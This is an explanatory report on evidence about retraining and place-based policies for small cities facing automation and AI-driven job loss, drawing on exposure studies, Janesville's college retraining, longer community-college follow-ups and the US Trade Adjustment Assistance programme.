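# Retraining and place-based policy for small cities facing automation: the evidence on what works

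## Which small cities are exposed to automation, and how policies to help them are judged

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It affects some places far more than others because places differ in the work their residents do. Governments worry about small cities in particular because many depend on one or two industries, or on a few large employers such as a car plant, a university or a state government. A technology that changes that work can remove a large share of local jobs within a few years. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, has used 250,000 people as the upper limit for a small metropolitan area, and "small city" has that meaning here unless a study uses another cut-off.

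Governments respond partly with policies for individuals, such as retraining, which prepares adults for a different occupation or industry. They also use place-based policies, which direct public spending, tax relief or services to a particular area. The evidence on both comes mostly from factory closures, import competition and long-standing poverty. Few of the programmes targeted automation, and evaluators have seldom measured a programme's effect on a whole small city, so applying the findings to job losses caused by AI requires a good deal of extrapolation.

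### Why a small city is vulnerable

Specialisation is part of the trouble, because a slump in one industry can be minor nationally but disastrous for a highly specialised region. The usual measure is the Krugman index, which adds up the gaps between a region's industry shares and the country's, then halves the total. If 40 per cent of a region's workers are in industries that employ 20 per cent of workers elsewhere, the index is 0.2. A fifth of the region's workers would then have to change industry for its mix of industries to match the rest of the country's. Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues (2026), in the local labour markets chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026*, put the average at about 0.2, with some regions at 0.5 or more.

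How displaced workers fare depends partly on who else is hiring. A displaced worker is someone who loses a steady job because the employer closes, moves or cuts the post. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, reviewed the research on how such workers fare in different labour markets. Bleakley and Lin had found that American workers who lost their jobs in plant closures were less likely to have to change occupation where employment was denser. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues found substantially larger earnings losses in sparsely populated areas, even after adjusting for differences between workers and between employers. Density is only a rough stand-in for city size, but when the main employer in a small city lets 800 people go, they all apply for the same few openings. Local shops lose customers at the same time, and the city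 loses tax revenue just as more residents need its help.

Most people don't leave when local jobs disappear. In most OECD countries, fewer than 3 per cent of people move between regions in a year, according to Barreto and colleagues, and older and less skilled workers often stay even when local prospects worsen. People stay because of family and friends, housing costs in the places with jobs, and a lack of savings for a deposit. Austria pays unemployed people who take a job in another region up to €260 a month for travel and €400 for a second home, which helps with the expense of moving but doesn't address family ties. The less people move, the more a local shock affects wages and the employment rate, the share of working-age residents who have a job.

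### Exposure estimates before and after generative AI

The early estimates put small cities at the top of the list. Frank, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, took 2014 employment figures for about 700 occupations in 380 American urban areas. They combined them with a probability of computerisation for each occupation, which two other researchers, Frey and Osborne, had estimated. A city's expected impact is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how many people do each job:

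$E_m = \sum_j p_j \, s_{mj}$

where $p_j$ is the probability for occupation $j$ and $s_{mj}$ is that occupation's share of employment in city $m$. The result was 0.65 for the 50 smallest cities together and 0.60 for the 50 largest. Large cities had more managers and technical professionals, whose work looked hard to automate, while small ones had more cashiers. A tenfold increase in city size went with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in expected impact. With a more conservative set of probabilities the fall was only 1.2 points, so the direction held up better than the size.

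*Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019), a Brookings report, used task data from the McKinsey Global Institute to estimate exposure to automation in US metropolitan areas. In those with under 250,000 people, the average worker had a job in which 48 per cent of tasks were potentially automatable. The figure reached about 55 per cent in small industrial metros such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina. University towns such as Ithaca, New York, and state capitals such as Bismarck, North Dakota, looked fairly safe. Exposure did not depend only on size. Among the 100 largest metros, it ranged from 39 per cent in Washington to 50 per cent in Toledo, Ohio, which put Toledo above the small-city average.

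These numbers are dated, because both studies dealt mainly with technologies that take over routine work, much of it physical. Generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes, codes and analyses, but does not weld or stock shelves. AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, is therefore highest in office work, which is more common in large cities. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts*, from February 2025, estimates that 43 per cent of workers in San Jose could see at least half their tasks change, against 31 per cent in Las Vegas. The gap is smaller when averaged over groups of counties: 35 per cent in highly urban ones and 30 per cent in rural ones. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, June 2026) also found higher exposure in urban areas, using records of what people do with Claude and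 giving tasks that users hand over entirely twice the weight of tasks they work on jointly with the model.

Individual towns rank differently on exposure to AI than on exposure to earlier automation. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a Tufts University index from March 2026, places Kokomo among the metros with the lowest projected job loss from AI and Ithaca among the 25 with the highest. Boulder, Colorado, which Frank and colleagues had identified as unusually resilient for a city of its type, is also among those 25. The index does not cover robots, so Kokomo's ranking does not mean its factories are safe from them. A town with an assembly plant and a large back office may have to deal with both technologies.

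Exposure scores don't measure job losses. When AI speeds up a task, it may make the worker more valuable or let one person do the work of two, and the score is the same in either case. Digital Planet used exposure to project the loss of 9.3 million American jobs over two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million depending on how fast firms adopt AI. The team deliberately left out any jobs that AI creates.

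The effects so far look milder than that, at least in total. Rice (2026), in *Local Economies in Motion*, summarised Stanford research for the National League of Cities in September 2026. The research found that workers in the most exposed occupations were not losing jobs at a higher rate than those in the least exposed. Firms that adopted AI across the business increased employment by 10 per cent in the following two years, although firms that were already growing may have been more likely to adopt it. The exception is early-career workers, whose employment has fallen in exposed occupations such as software development and customer service, so a small city could lose its entry-level office jobs without any layoffs.

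### Who would cope worst with losing a job

Adaptive capacity is how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. Manning and Aguirre built an index of it for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 per cent of the American workforce. For each occupation they measured the median worker's readily available savings minus unsecured debt, the share of workers aged 55 or over, how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other (preferably growing) occupations, and, to gauge local openings, how dense the labour markets are where its workers typically live. They put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the occupations.

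Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as software developers, financial managers and lawyers. But 6.1 million combined high exposure with adaptive capacity in the bottom quarter. About 86 per cent of them are women, according to the Brookings version of the work, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, January 2026). They are mostly office clerks, secretaries, receptionists and similar workers.

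The share of workers who would struggle most to find another job is highest in smaller metros, college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming, Stillwater in Oklahoma, Springfield in Illinois and Frankfort in Kentucky, because universities and state governments employ many clerks. These places looked insulated in 2019, but now both their professionals, who raise their exposure, and their administrative workers are a concern.

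Still, the differences between places are modest. The share runs from 2.4 to 6.9 per cent across 927 metropolitan and smaller "micropolitan" areas, but Manning and Aguirre found 90 per cent of areas between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent, and big cities have the largest number of vulnerable workers. The index scores each occupation, so a secretary in Laramie gets the same score as one in Chicago, despite having far fewer employers within driving distance. The map of where vulnerable occupations cluster therefore probably understates how much harder the same layoff would be in a small place. The evidence behind the index also comes mainly from fairly isolated job losses. If AI cut several related office occupations at once, a clerk's transferable skills would be worth less than the score implies.

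### What earlier shocks did to regions and to workers

Barreto and colleagues have the broadest recent evidence on what happens after jobs disappear. They used records linking workers to their employers in 14 countries, including the United States, Canada, Germany and France, for 2000 to 2022. To measure each region's exposure to trade and, separately, to technology, they multiplied each industry's initial share of local employment by the change that hit that industry, then added up the results. They compared employment in more and less exposed regions year by year, controlling for initial differences such as the size of the manufacturing sector. Because the records follow people from job to job, they could also split each change in local employment into workers switching industry, moving region, going in or out of work, and ageing into or out of the workforce.

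The trade shock was the surge of imports from China and from Central and Eastern Europe between 2000 and 2007. By 2018, a region one standard deviation more exposed than average (roughly the 80th to 90th percentile) had lost about one in seven manufacturing jobs in the United States and one in ten in Western Europe. Job gains outside manufacturing exceeded these losses from 2013 in the United States and from 2015 in Western Europe. In Germany they did so from the start, while Canada had still not recovered.

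The new jobs mostly went to people other than the workers who left manufacturing. Moves from manufacturing into other sectors account for only 12 per cent of the manufacturing decline in Western Europe and 14 per cent in the United States, and moves between regions account for about as little. In the United States, most of the decline came from older workers retiring from factories and younger ones starting their careers elsewhere. Many mid-career workers went without a job for a long time.

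The American figures come from *Places versus People*, a working paper by Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025). Exposed places gained jobs relative to their initial population, but their employment rates fell by more than elsewhere. Both can happen when the population grows faster than the number of jobs. For example, if a town goes from 100 working-age residents and 60 jobs to 110 residents and 62 jobs, jobs per initial resident rise from 60 to 62 per cent, while the employment rate falls from 60 to 56 per cent. In the exposed areas, fewer former factory workers left than elsewhere; in the paper's words, they "age in place". Their earnings never fully recovered. Young people, many of them from minorities or born abroad, took first jobs in restaurants, shops, clinics and schools.

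The results for technology are more positive, but they are less directly relevant to small cities facing automation. Barreto and colleagues measured exposure by worldwide patent applications for digital technologies between 2012 and 2021. Exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain in total employment of 0.4 percentage points of the initial working-age population between 2012 and 2017, in both Europe and the United States. However, regions whose industries used technologies that replace routine manual work lost such jobs, except in Germany, and the affected workers left employment instead of moving to other regions. Most of this evidence predates generative AI, which may affect clerical work in ways that the patented technologies did not. The regressions also give more weight to regions with more workers, so the averages reflect places like Munich more than towns of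 80,000.

Whether the technology results or the trade results are the better guide for a small city facing AI depends on how jobs are lost. If firms use AI across many kinds of work and expand, the technology results are the closer match. If one large employer closes its claims-processing centre, the city's situation is much more like the trade shock, and a recovery in the number of jobs ten years later would do little for the people who used to work there.

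### The policies on offer

Governments have mostly tried the same set of policies, often combining several. In sector programmes, a type of retraining, the provider designs the training with employers in one high-demand industry, screens applicants and places them in jobs there. Evaluators have to rule out a different alternative explanation for each policy's apparent effects.

| Policy | How it works | What an evaluator has to rule out |
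|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Pays for courses leading to another occupation or industry | Trainees would have found equally good jobs anyway |
| Income support | Replaces part of a lost wage, or tops up a lower-paid new job | Workers would have returned to work just as soon and on the same pay |
| Zones | Cut taxes for firms or investors in a designated area | Firms only moved in from across the boundary |
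| Investment grants | Pay part of a firm's cost of new buildings or equipment | The firm would have invested without the grant |
| Deals with employers | Offer one firm tax relief, land or roads to win a site | The firm had already chosen the site |
| Public investment | Builds power, transport, colleges or other shared assets | The area was about to grow in any case |
| Diversification | Encourages new industries, so that the city depends less on one | The city already had what new industries look for |

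### How evaluators judge them

Every entry in the last column is about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy and cannot be observed. *Understanding additionality and deadweight*, from What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evaluations of local economic policy, points out that businesses are setting up, moving and expanding all the time. Comparing the city before and after the policy is therefore not enough, and the evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual from people or places that did not get the policy.

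A randomised trial uses a lottery to create comparable groups. If 1,000 people apply for 500 training places and a lottery decides who gets in, the two groups should be alike except for the training, and any later difference in their earnings is the effect of the offer, apart from chance variation. Such trials are feasible for training courses but rare for whole cities, because governments seldom choose the location of investments such as car plants at random.

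To evaluate place-based policies, economists more often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in treated places with the change in similar untreated ones. Suppose the employment rate rises from 66 to 69 per cent in a subsidised city and from 67 to 69 per cent in comparable cities. The estimated effect is three percentage points minus two, or one point. This estimate is valid only if the rates would have changed by the same amount without the subsidy. Suitable comparison cities are hard to find for a small city with one dominant employer, and a single plant opening in a neighbouring county can affect the estimate more than the policy does.

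Many of the figures that councils and firms publish come instead from economic impact assessments, which take the expected activity and adjust it with assumed percentages. These assessments can be useful for planning, but What Works Growth's *Understanding impact evaluation* (2024) states that they cannot establish cause.

Adjusting for deadweight and displacement matters whichever method supplies the adjustments. Deadweight is subsidised jobs or training that would have happened anyway. Displacement occurs when the workers, firms or places that get help gain at the expense of others; the term does not refer to displaced workers. What Works Growth's *Understanding tradable non tradable sectors* gives the example of a council that offers marketing advice to some hair salons, whose extra customers probably come from other salons nearby. A factory that sells to the whole country is less likely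 to take business from other local firms.

The local multiplier works in the other direction. When a new employer and its workers spend money in a place, they create further jobs there. What Works Growth's *What does the evidence tell us about the employment multiplier effect* draws on 18 studies. On average, one extra job in a business that sells beyond the area led to about one more in local services such as shops and restaurants. A highly skilled job led to 2.5 more local service jobs, while a public-sector job led to only about 0.25 jobs in the private sector.

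A hypothetical city of 150,000 people gives a manufacturer $42 million in subsidies. Two years later, the mayor announces 1,000 new jobs.

| Step | Assumption | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The factory employs 1,000 people | 1,000 |
| Deadweight | 300 of the jobs would have come without the subsidy | 700 |
| Displacement | Other local firms lose 140 jobs to the new competitor | 560 |
| Local multiplier | Half a job in local services for each of the 560, or 280 more | 840 |
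| Newcomers | People who moved in for work take 40 per cent, or 336 | 504 |

The multiplier here is below the average of about one, on the guess that residents of a small city do a lot of their spending elsewhere. The city has 840 jobs it would not otherwise have, and existing residents hold 504 of them. Cost per job, the public money spent divided by these 840 jobs, is $50,000, compared with the $42,000 that would appear in the mayor's press release. The cost per job held by an existing resident is about $83,000.

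The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a multiplier of one, the city gains 1,120 jobs, more than the mayor announced. If instead 700 of the original 1,000 jobs would have come anyway, and everything else stays in proportion, existing residents end up with 216 jobs at about $194,000 each. Deadweight, the jobs that would have come anyway, reduces the estimate most because it is subtracted first, which shrinks every later figure. It is also the hardest number for outsiders to check, since only the firm knows what it would have done.

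The national treasury also has to count losses elsewhere in the country, which a mayor can reasonably ignore. If the manufacturer closed a plant in another state to open this one, the country may have gained nothing. What Works Growth's *The evolution of local multipliers* notes that the multiplier jobs may be no net gain either.

The 504 jobs also may not go to the people who needed them. School leavers and residents who already had work may get them instead of a clerk whose post disappeared. To find out, an evaluator has to follow the displaced workers and compare their earnings before the layoff with their earnings for some years after it.

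## Janesville, Wisconsin: college retraining after a car plant closed

Janesville is a Wisconsin city of 63,000 people where General Motors made cars from 1923 until December 23, 2008. More than 1,700 laid-off workers from the area then went back to college. Amy Goldstein, a Washington Post journalist, used state wage records to find out how they fared. She published the results in 2012 with ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and later in her book *Janesville*. By 2011, those who had retrained were less likely to have a job than laid-off workers who hadn't, and they earned less.

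The comparison has serious flaws, and better studies with longer follow-ups found that college raised displaced workers' earnings. But Janesville had very few jobs to retrain for, and those studies can't rule out the same problem elsewhere.

### The closure and the college

Nearly 3,000 people lost their jobs at the GM plant in 2008. Lear Seating, a factory where nearly 800 people made the plant's seats, closed on the same day as the plant. Mass layoffs in the area eliminated more than 5,000 jobs, not counting those at restaurants, shops and daycare centres that closed as the local economy declined. The national recession hit at the same time, so nobody can say how many of these losses the plant closure alone caused.

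The unemployment rate had fallen to 4 per cent by 2015, its lowest since the start of the century, according to What Works Growth's *3 lessons for UK cities from Janesville*. But none of the new jobs paid $28 an hour, the average for most jobs at the plant. The rate also excludes people who retired early, moved away or gave up looking, so it doesn't measure how many assembly workers were back in work. Residents are still arguing about what kind of employer they want, and in November 2026 voters passed a referendum limiting data centres, according to Schulz's *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (2026).

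Most laid-off workers who went back to school chose Blackhawk Technical College, a two-year college that teaches only vocational courses. It added 88 class sections, hired extra instructors and taught on Saturdays. It also started a computer boot camp, because many of the factory workers didn't know how to turn on a computer. Each of its programmes already had an advisory committee of local employers, so the college had the close links with business that advocates of retraining usually ask for.

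Blackhawk also got $2 million from Congress for a more intensive scheme, which began in early 2010 with 125 students. Those ready for college-level work chose between IT and clinical laboratory technology, two fields that the college and the county job centre thought promising. The others, whose reading, writing or maths was at the level of a 12- to 15-year-old, got a semester of extra teaching and tutoring, then ten weeks of training in welding, business or nursing assistance.

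Much more money came from other sources. Bob Borremans, who ran the job centre, estimated that training subsidies in the county totalled $9 million to $10 million over a couple of years. Federal aid for workers displaced by trade supported 544 Blackhawk students in the 2010 fiscal year.

The college couldn't give most of its laid-off students much individual attention. By its own estimate, only 10 to 15 per cent saw a counsellor one-on-one. One in three had to take remedial classes before starting a programme. Nursing paid well, but students waited two or three years to get into the required courses. About a third of the laid-off students graduated, the same as the national rate for community colleges.

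### What the wage records showed

Goldstein and two labour economists, Kevin Hollenbeck and Laura Dresser, linked Blackhawk's student records to Wisconsin's records of unemployment claims and quarterly wages, as ProPublica's *Inside the Janesville Data* explains. The retrained group was 1,740 laid-off workers who started classes between the summers of 2008 and 2010. The comparison group was about 28,000 people in the same two counties who claimed unemployment benefits between summer 2008 and autumn 2011 and did not attend the college. For both groups, the team compared 2007, before the layoffs, with the year ending in June 2011.

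| | Retrained at Blackhawk | Did not retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Had a job by 2011 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| Had earnings in every quarter of the final year | About a third | About half |
| Quarterly earnings before | About $5,200 | $6,744 |
| Quarterly earnings after | $3,348 | $6,210 |
| Change | −36% | −8% |

The employment rates and dollar amounts are either figures Goldstein gave reporters in 2018, according to Axios' *Retraining isn't a clear answer to lost jobs* (2018), or calculated from them. The earnings figures include only people who had some work.

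The gap startled Goldstein, so she re-ran the comparison in several ways. She looked only at the people working the most, took out a few hundred who were still in college, and then counted only those who had graduated. The retrained workers did worse every time. Choosing a field that local experts thought promising didn't help either. Slightly less than two-thirds of those students had any earnings in the final year, the same share as among everyone else at the college.

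### Whether the comparison was fair

People chose whether to go to college, and those with the best job prospects, such as an expected call back from an old employer or an offer from a new one, had the least reason to start a two-year course. Goldstein raised this possibility herself, but the team couldn't test it properly because the records didn't show how much education the comparison group had.

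The two groups also seem to have differed from the start. Goldstein reported in 2012 that they had earned about the same before the recession, but the later figures imply that the retrained workers had earned over a fifth less. (One source may use means and the other medians.) A group that earned less before would probably earn less afterwards too, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained workers' pay fell by about $1,350 a quarter more than the others' did. Selection could explain the extra fall only if the people who enrolled were those whose prospects had worsened most. That is plausible, since losing an occupation for good is a strong reason to retrain.

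The comparison group is also odd. A full-time worker on $28 an hour earns about $14,500 a quarter, more than twice what the typical person in either group earned in 2007. Most of these people were evidently not full-time assembly workers, so we can learn little from the results about GM's own workforce. The unemployment claims also run to autumn 2011, a few months after the earnings records stop, so some of the 28,000 may have lost their jobs after the team measured their "new" earnings. That would make the comparison group look better than it should.

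The short follow-up is probably the biggest problem. Mike Vaughn, a union officer at Lear, started a course in human resources in autumn 2009, finished it in May 2011 and had a job in the field within weeks. The records end in June 2011, so they would cover almost none of his new career. His new job paid about half his old salary, so a longer follow-up would still have shown a large loss, but a much smaller one than the records for that year imply.

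### Longer follow-ups in Washington State and Ohio

*Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2002) measures how laid-off workers fare after community college. It covers about 97,000 people in Washington State who lost jobs between 1990 and 1994 after at least three years with the same employer. About 16,000 of them later earned community college credits. State records showed each person's quarterly earnings from 1987 to 1995, and college transcripts showed which courses they had passed.

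With several years of earnings from before the layoff, the economists could compare each worker with his or her own past. Their preferred model allows everyone a different level of pay and a different rate of growth, and it lets the damage from losing a job vary with age, sex, industry and other characteristics. It also allows for a bad patch just after college. In a simpler version of the model, the effect of having attended on a man's quarterly earnings, in dollars, is

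$\Delta_k = 385 - \frac{839}{k}$

where $k$ is the number of quarters since he left college. In the first quarter he earns about $450 less than he would have without going. By the third he is about $105 ahead, and the gain eventually approaches $385. Over the first year as a whole, though, he averages a loss of about $50 a quarter. An evaluator who stopped there would conclude that college had been a waste of time, and Goldstein's records stop at about that point for many of the Blackhawk students.

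Selection was a problem in Washington too. Men who completed even a single credit seemed to earn several per cent more, which one short course is unlikely to explain. Jacobson and colleagues attributed most of this difference to the sort of person who enrols, so they set it aside and compared students who took more credits with those who took fewer. By that comparison, a full academic year of study raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. The average student completed only about two-thirds of a year.

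The gains depended heavily on the subject. A year of technical courses, including maths, science, health care, skilled trades and software, raised earnings by about 14 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women. About a third of the increase came from higher hourly pay and the rest from working more. For other courses, including business, sales, humanities and basic skills, the estimated gain was about 4 per cent and could easily have been zero. Women took only about a third of their credits in technical subjects. This matters for AI because the office workers whom Manning and Aguirre identified as most at risk are mostly women, and clerks may see a business course as the natural next step.

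These estimates may be too low. The economists checked for an "effect" of college in the months before students enrolled, when there could not be one. Future students were already earning less than the model predicted. They would probably have kept earning less without college, so the model may understate the effect of college on their earnings.

But even a good return on retraining replaces only a small part of the lost earnings. A year of study raised men's earnings by about $390 a quarter, while displaced workers still earned roughly $2,000 a quarter less than their earlier peak four years after the layoff. For society, the benefits of the courses these workers actually took exceeded the costs by only about 7 per cent. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a later article by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, argued that public spending on retraining was far too small to make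 up for such losses.

Washington's economy in the early 1990s was weak, but much less so than Janesville's in 2009. Ohio is a closer match because it is a manufacturing state that went through the same recession. In *Further Education During Unemployment*, Leung and Pei (2023) studied Ohioans who claimed unemployment benefits between 2004 and 2011. They matched those who enrolled at a community college or technical centre within two years of a layoff with people who had similar work histories and did not enroll. The students earned less than the others for the first two years, then about 6 per cent more in the third and fourth. Among the earliest students, whom the researchers could follow for longer, the gain had grown to 13 per cent after ten years.

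These results suggest that the short follow-up explains much of the Janesville result. Someone who enrolled at Blackhawk in autumn 2009 had started less than two years before the records ended. Dropping out looks less important, since the Ohio students benefited on average even though only 26 per cent had gained a credential within four years.

Retraining can be worthwhile even in a recession. Leung and Pei found larger gains for people who enrolled during the Great Recession and looked for work after hiring had picked up. The gains seem to depend on whether there are vacancies when students finish. In Ohio, they came mainly from people who moved into new industries, above all health care, and the statewide average includes both cities with several hospitals and towns with none.

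### Why training adds few jobs where vacancies are scarce

When St Mary's, a new hospital, opened in Janesville in January 2012, it received 13,000 applications for 350 jobs, some from people who applied for every post. The hospital wanted staff who could start without further training, and its human resources director knew of only three hires who had lost a job and retrained at Blackhawk. The director sat on the college's governing board, so a lack of contact with employers does not explain the low number.

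Suppose 500 people in a small city are looking for work, and employers will fill 100 vacancies whether or not anyone retrains. Each person has a 20 per cent chance of a job. A college then trains 100 of the 500, and employers become twice as likely to choose a trained applicant as an untrained one. The trained group gets 33 of the jobs, and the other 400 people get 67. The city has as many people in work as it would have had without the course, but 13 jobs have gone to trained people instead of untrained ones. An evaluator who compares the two groups would find that 33 per cent of the trained have jobs against 17 per cent of the rest, which would make the course look very successful.

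Training can add jobs if it lets an employer fill a post that would have stayed empty or helps persuade a firm to come. Blackhawk was trying to do the latter when it drew up courses for SHINE Medical Technologies, a start-up that planned a plant with more than 100 jobs. The plant would not open before 2015. "We may have trained too many people," Borremans said.

The best evidence on whether helping some job seekers hurts others comes from France. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial of job-search help, not retraining. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker who met them weekly and looked for suitable vacancies, and the government paid the agencies partly by results. Participants were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had generally been out of stable work for six months or more.

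The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar areas, then ran two lotteries. Within each group, the first lottery decided whether the agencies would offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of an area's eligible job seekers. The second picked the individuals. An ordinary trial has only the second lottery, so it can only compare people who got an offer with neighbours who didn't, and the programme may have harmed those neighbours. With both lotteries, the researchers could also compare those neighbours with similar people in areas where nobody got an offer.

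After eight months, job seekers who were offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than neighbours who were not, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of social policies. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the programme, so most of the apparent benefit came from other job seekers losing out. Only about a third of those offered the programme took it up, and the rest faced the same extra competition as their neighbours. The advantage had disappeared by twelve months.

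Displacement was worst where jobs were hardest to find. In regions with above-average unemployment, among people who entered the trial as the 2008 recession took hold, job seekers without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas without the programme. Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement in the other areas and periods. They had expected this from a model in which a job seeker's chances depend on the number of vacancies relative to the total amount of effective searching:

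$\theta = \frac{v}{u_0 + e\,u_1}$

Here $v$ is the number of vacancies, $u_0$ is the number of job seekers without help, $u_1$ is the number with help, and $e > 1$ is how much more effective the help makes their search. If firms respond to better applicants by opening enough new posts, $\theta$ stays the same and nobody loses. If they can't, because their machines, buildings and managers are fixed in the short run, $\theta$ falls and so do the chances of everyone without help. In a slump, firms are short of customers, so better applicants lead to very little extra hiring.

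The researchers roughly calculated that for every 1,000 participants, 36 got long-term jobs they would not otherwise have had, while 48 other people lost out. They warned against taking the net loss literally, because the margin of error includes zero. The displacement was clear for men but not for women, which the team could not fully explain. It also did not clearly increase with the share of people who got an offer, although in theory it should.

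The findings on young French graduates also may not apply to American factory workers with an average age of 36. Retraining may displace fewer people than placement help does, because it can give workers skills that local employers are short of. However, Crépon and colleagues cite a study by Ferracci, Jolivet and van den Berg of training for young unemployed people in France, which found that the benefit shrank as the share of trainees in the local labour market rose. Evidence from other countries is mixed, and an evaluation of a British programme for unemployed young people found no significant harm to those outside it.

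What Works Growth (2016), a review of 71 evaluations, concluded instead that a programme's design mattered more than the state of the economy. That fits the Ohio results, but most evaluations of help for the unemployed compare people within the same area, so they cannot detect jobs that trainees take from their neighbours. The review also found it hard to generalise about training that responds to a local shock, because the programmes are so closely tailored to the place.

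Retrained workers probably displaced few other job seekers in Janesville, since they made up only about 6 per cent of the two groups in Goldstein's analysis. The lack of vacancies affected everybody, and the county's development director thought people would have to look further afield. A Chrysler plant in Belvidere, Illinois, was hiring 1,800 workers. Jeremy Torpy, a former GM worker who had retrained in IT and ended up wrapping meat in a supermarket, turned down an offer there. It meant driving two hours a day for not much more than half his old GM pay, after petrol. If the national economy were healthy, commuting would be a better option for office workers who lost their jobs to AI, unless employers in the neighbouring cities were cutting the same jobs.

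## Trade Adjustment Assistance: long retraining, income support and wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a US federal programme for people who lose their jobs because of imports or because their employer moves production abroad. The federal trade aid for Blackhawk students came from TAA. Congress created it in 1962, and it became the country's largest and longest-running scheme for retraining displaced workers. It offered up to two years of training, and income support that lasted much longer than ordinary unemployment insurance. Older workers who took a lower-paid job could also get wage insurance, which temporarily topped up their pay.

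TAA has taken no new cases since July 2022, and its two main evaluations conflict on whether the retraining worked. One found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs. The other found that approval for TAA raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. The evidence on wage insurance is more encouraging, though it comes mainly from workers close to 50.

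### From a petition to a payment

To start the process, an employer, a union, a state job centre or a group of at least three workers had to petition the Labor Department within a year of the layoff. An investigator in Washington decided whether imports or a move abroad had caused the job losses, and could subpoena the company's records. If the department certified the petition, everyone laid off from that plant over about three years could claim, whoever had filed it. The Congressional Research Service (2015) gives the example of a petition certified on June 1, 2010, for layoffs that had started that March. It covered everyone in the group who lost a job up to June 1, 2012.

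Between 1974 and 2016, petitions covered about 8.2 million workers, and the department approved about 63 per cent of them, according to *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018). The benefits changed several times. The table gives the 2002 rules, which applied to workers in the first of the two evaluations.

| Benefit | What the worker got | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Course fees for up to two years, plus remedial classes | A place on an approved course |
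| Income support | Payments equal to unemployment benefit for up to 78 weeks after that benefit ran out, or 104 with remedial classes | Full-time training, though officials could waive this for the first 26 weeks |
| Job search and relocation | 90 per cent of the cost | No suitable job nearby |
| Health insurance | A tax credit for 65 per cent of the premium | Eligibility for TAA payments |
| Wage insurance | Half the gap between old and new pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total | Aged 50 or over, with a new job within 26 weeks |

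Hyman puts TAA's median annual spending per trainee at $15,000 for living costs and $7,500 for the course. Job-search and relocation allowances made up less than 0.1 per cent of spending, so the programme paid very few people to leave places that had no work for them.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a new job at a lower wage, whereas unemployment benefit stops when they start work. For example, a 54-year-old machinist who earned $40,000 and takes a job at $30,000 would get an extra $5,000 a year for two years, while gaining experience and perhaps a rise. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) reports that, according to state officials, very few eligible workers used the original version. Many had never heard of it or couldn't find a job within the required 26 weeks, and claiming it meant giving up TAA's training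 and income support.

### Who missed out

TAA did not cover workers displaced by automation alone. Furniture workers who lost their jobs because of Chinese imports could get two years of training, while those replaced by robots got only the help open to any unemployed person. Until 2009, the programme also excluded service workers, such as the staff of a call centre that moved abroad. Tighter eligibility rules returned in July 2021, a year before the programme closed to new cases.

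D'Amico and Schochet found that only about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit from Trade Adjustment Assistance, such as training or income support. After Owens-Illinois closed its plant in the small town of Clarion, Pennsylvania, the government approved a petition covering the whole workforce. Six years later, about 35 people had gone back to college or finished a course, according to the National Skills Coalition's *How the losers in America's trade policies got left behind*.

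### The matched comparison

The Labor Department hired the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates to evaluate TAA under the 2002 rules. They couldn't run a randomised trial because every eligible worker had a right to the benefits. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) instead compared workers covered by petitions certified in 26 states in the year to October 2006 with ineligible people from the same areas who had lost manufacturing jobs at about the same time. It matched the two groups on age, education, health, past earnings, length of service and other characteristics. The main results come from surveys of 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers, which followed most of them for about four years.

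TAA increased training. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with 6 weeks for the comparison group, and 51 per cent gained a qualification, compared with 21 per cent. But in the fourth year participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group, although they worked almost as many weeks (33 against 35). Younger participants had roughly caught up by then, but older ones had not. Of the participants who had trained for an occupation and had a job in the fourth year, only 37 per cent were working in that occupation.

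This comparison probably made TAA look less effective than it was. TAA's income support began only after ordinary unemployment benefit ran out, usually after 26 weeks, and 93 per cent of participants received it. Nearly all participants had therefore used up their benefit, while the comparison group included people who had found a job within a fortnight. When the evaluators limited the comparison group to workers who had also used up their benefit, participants worked about three weeks more than that group in the fourth year and earned about the same. This second result probably overstates how well TAA worked, since some participants may have stayed on benefits because TAA offered them a course and further payments.

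The trainees also had bad timing. About half finished their courses after the 2008 recession had begun, whereas many of the comparison workers had found jobs before it. The survey ended too early to show whether the trainees did better in the recovery, as Leung and Pei later found that students in Ohio did.

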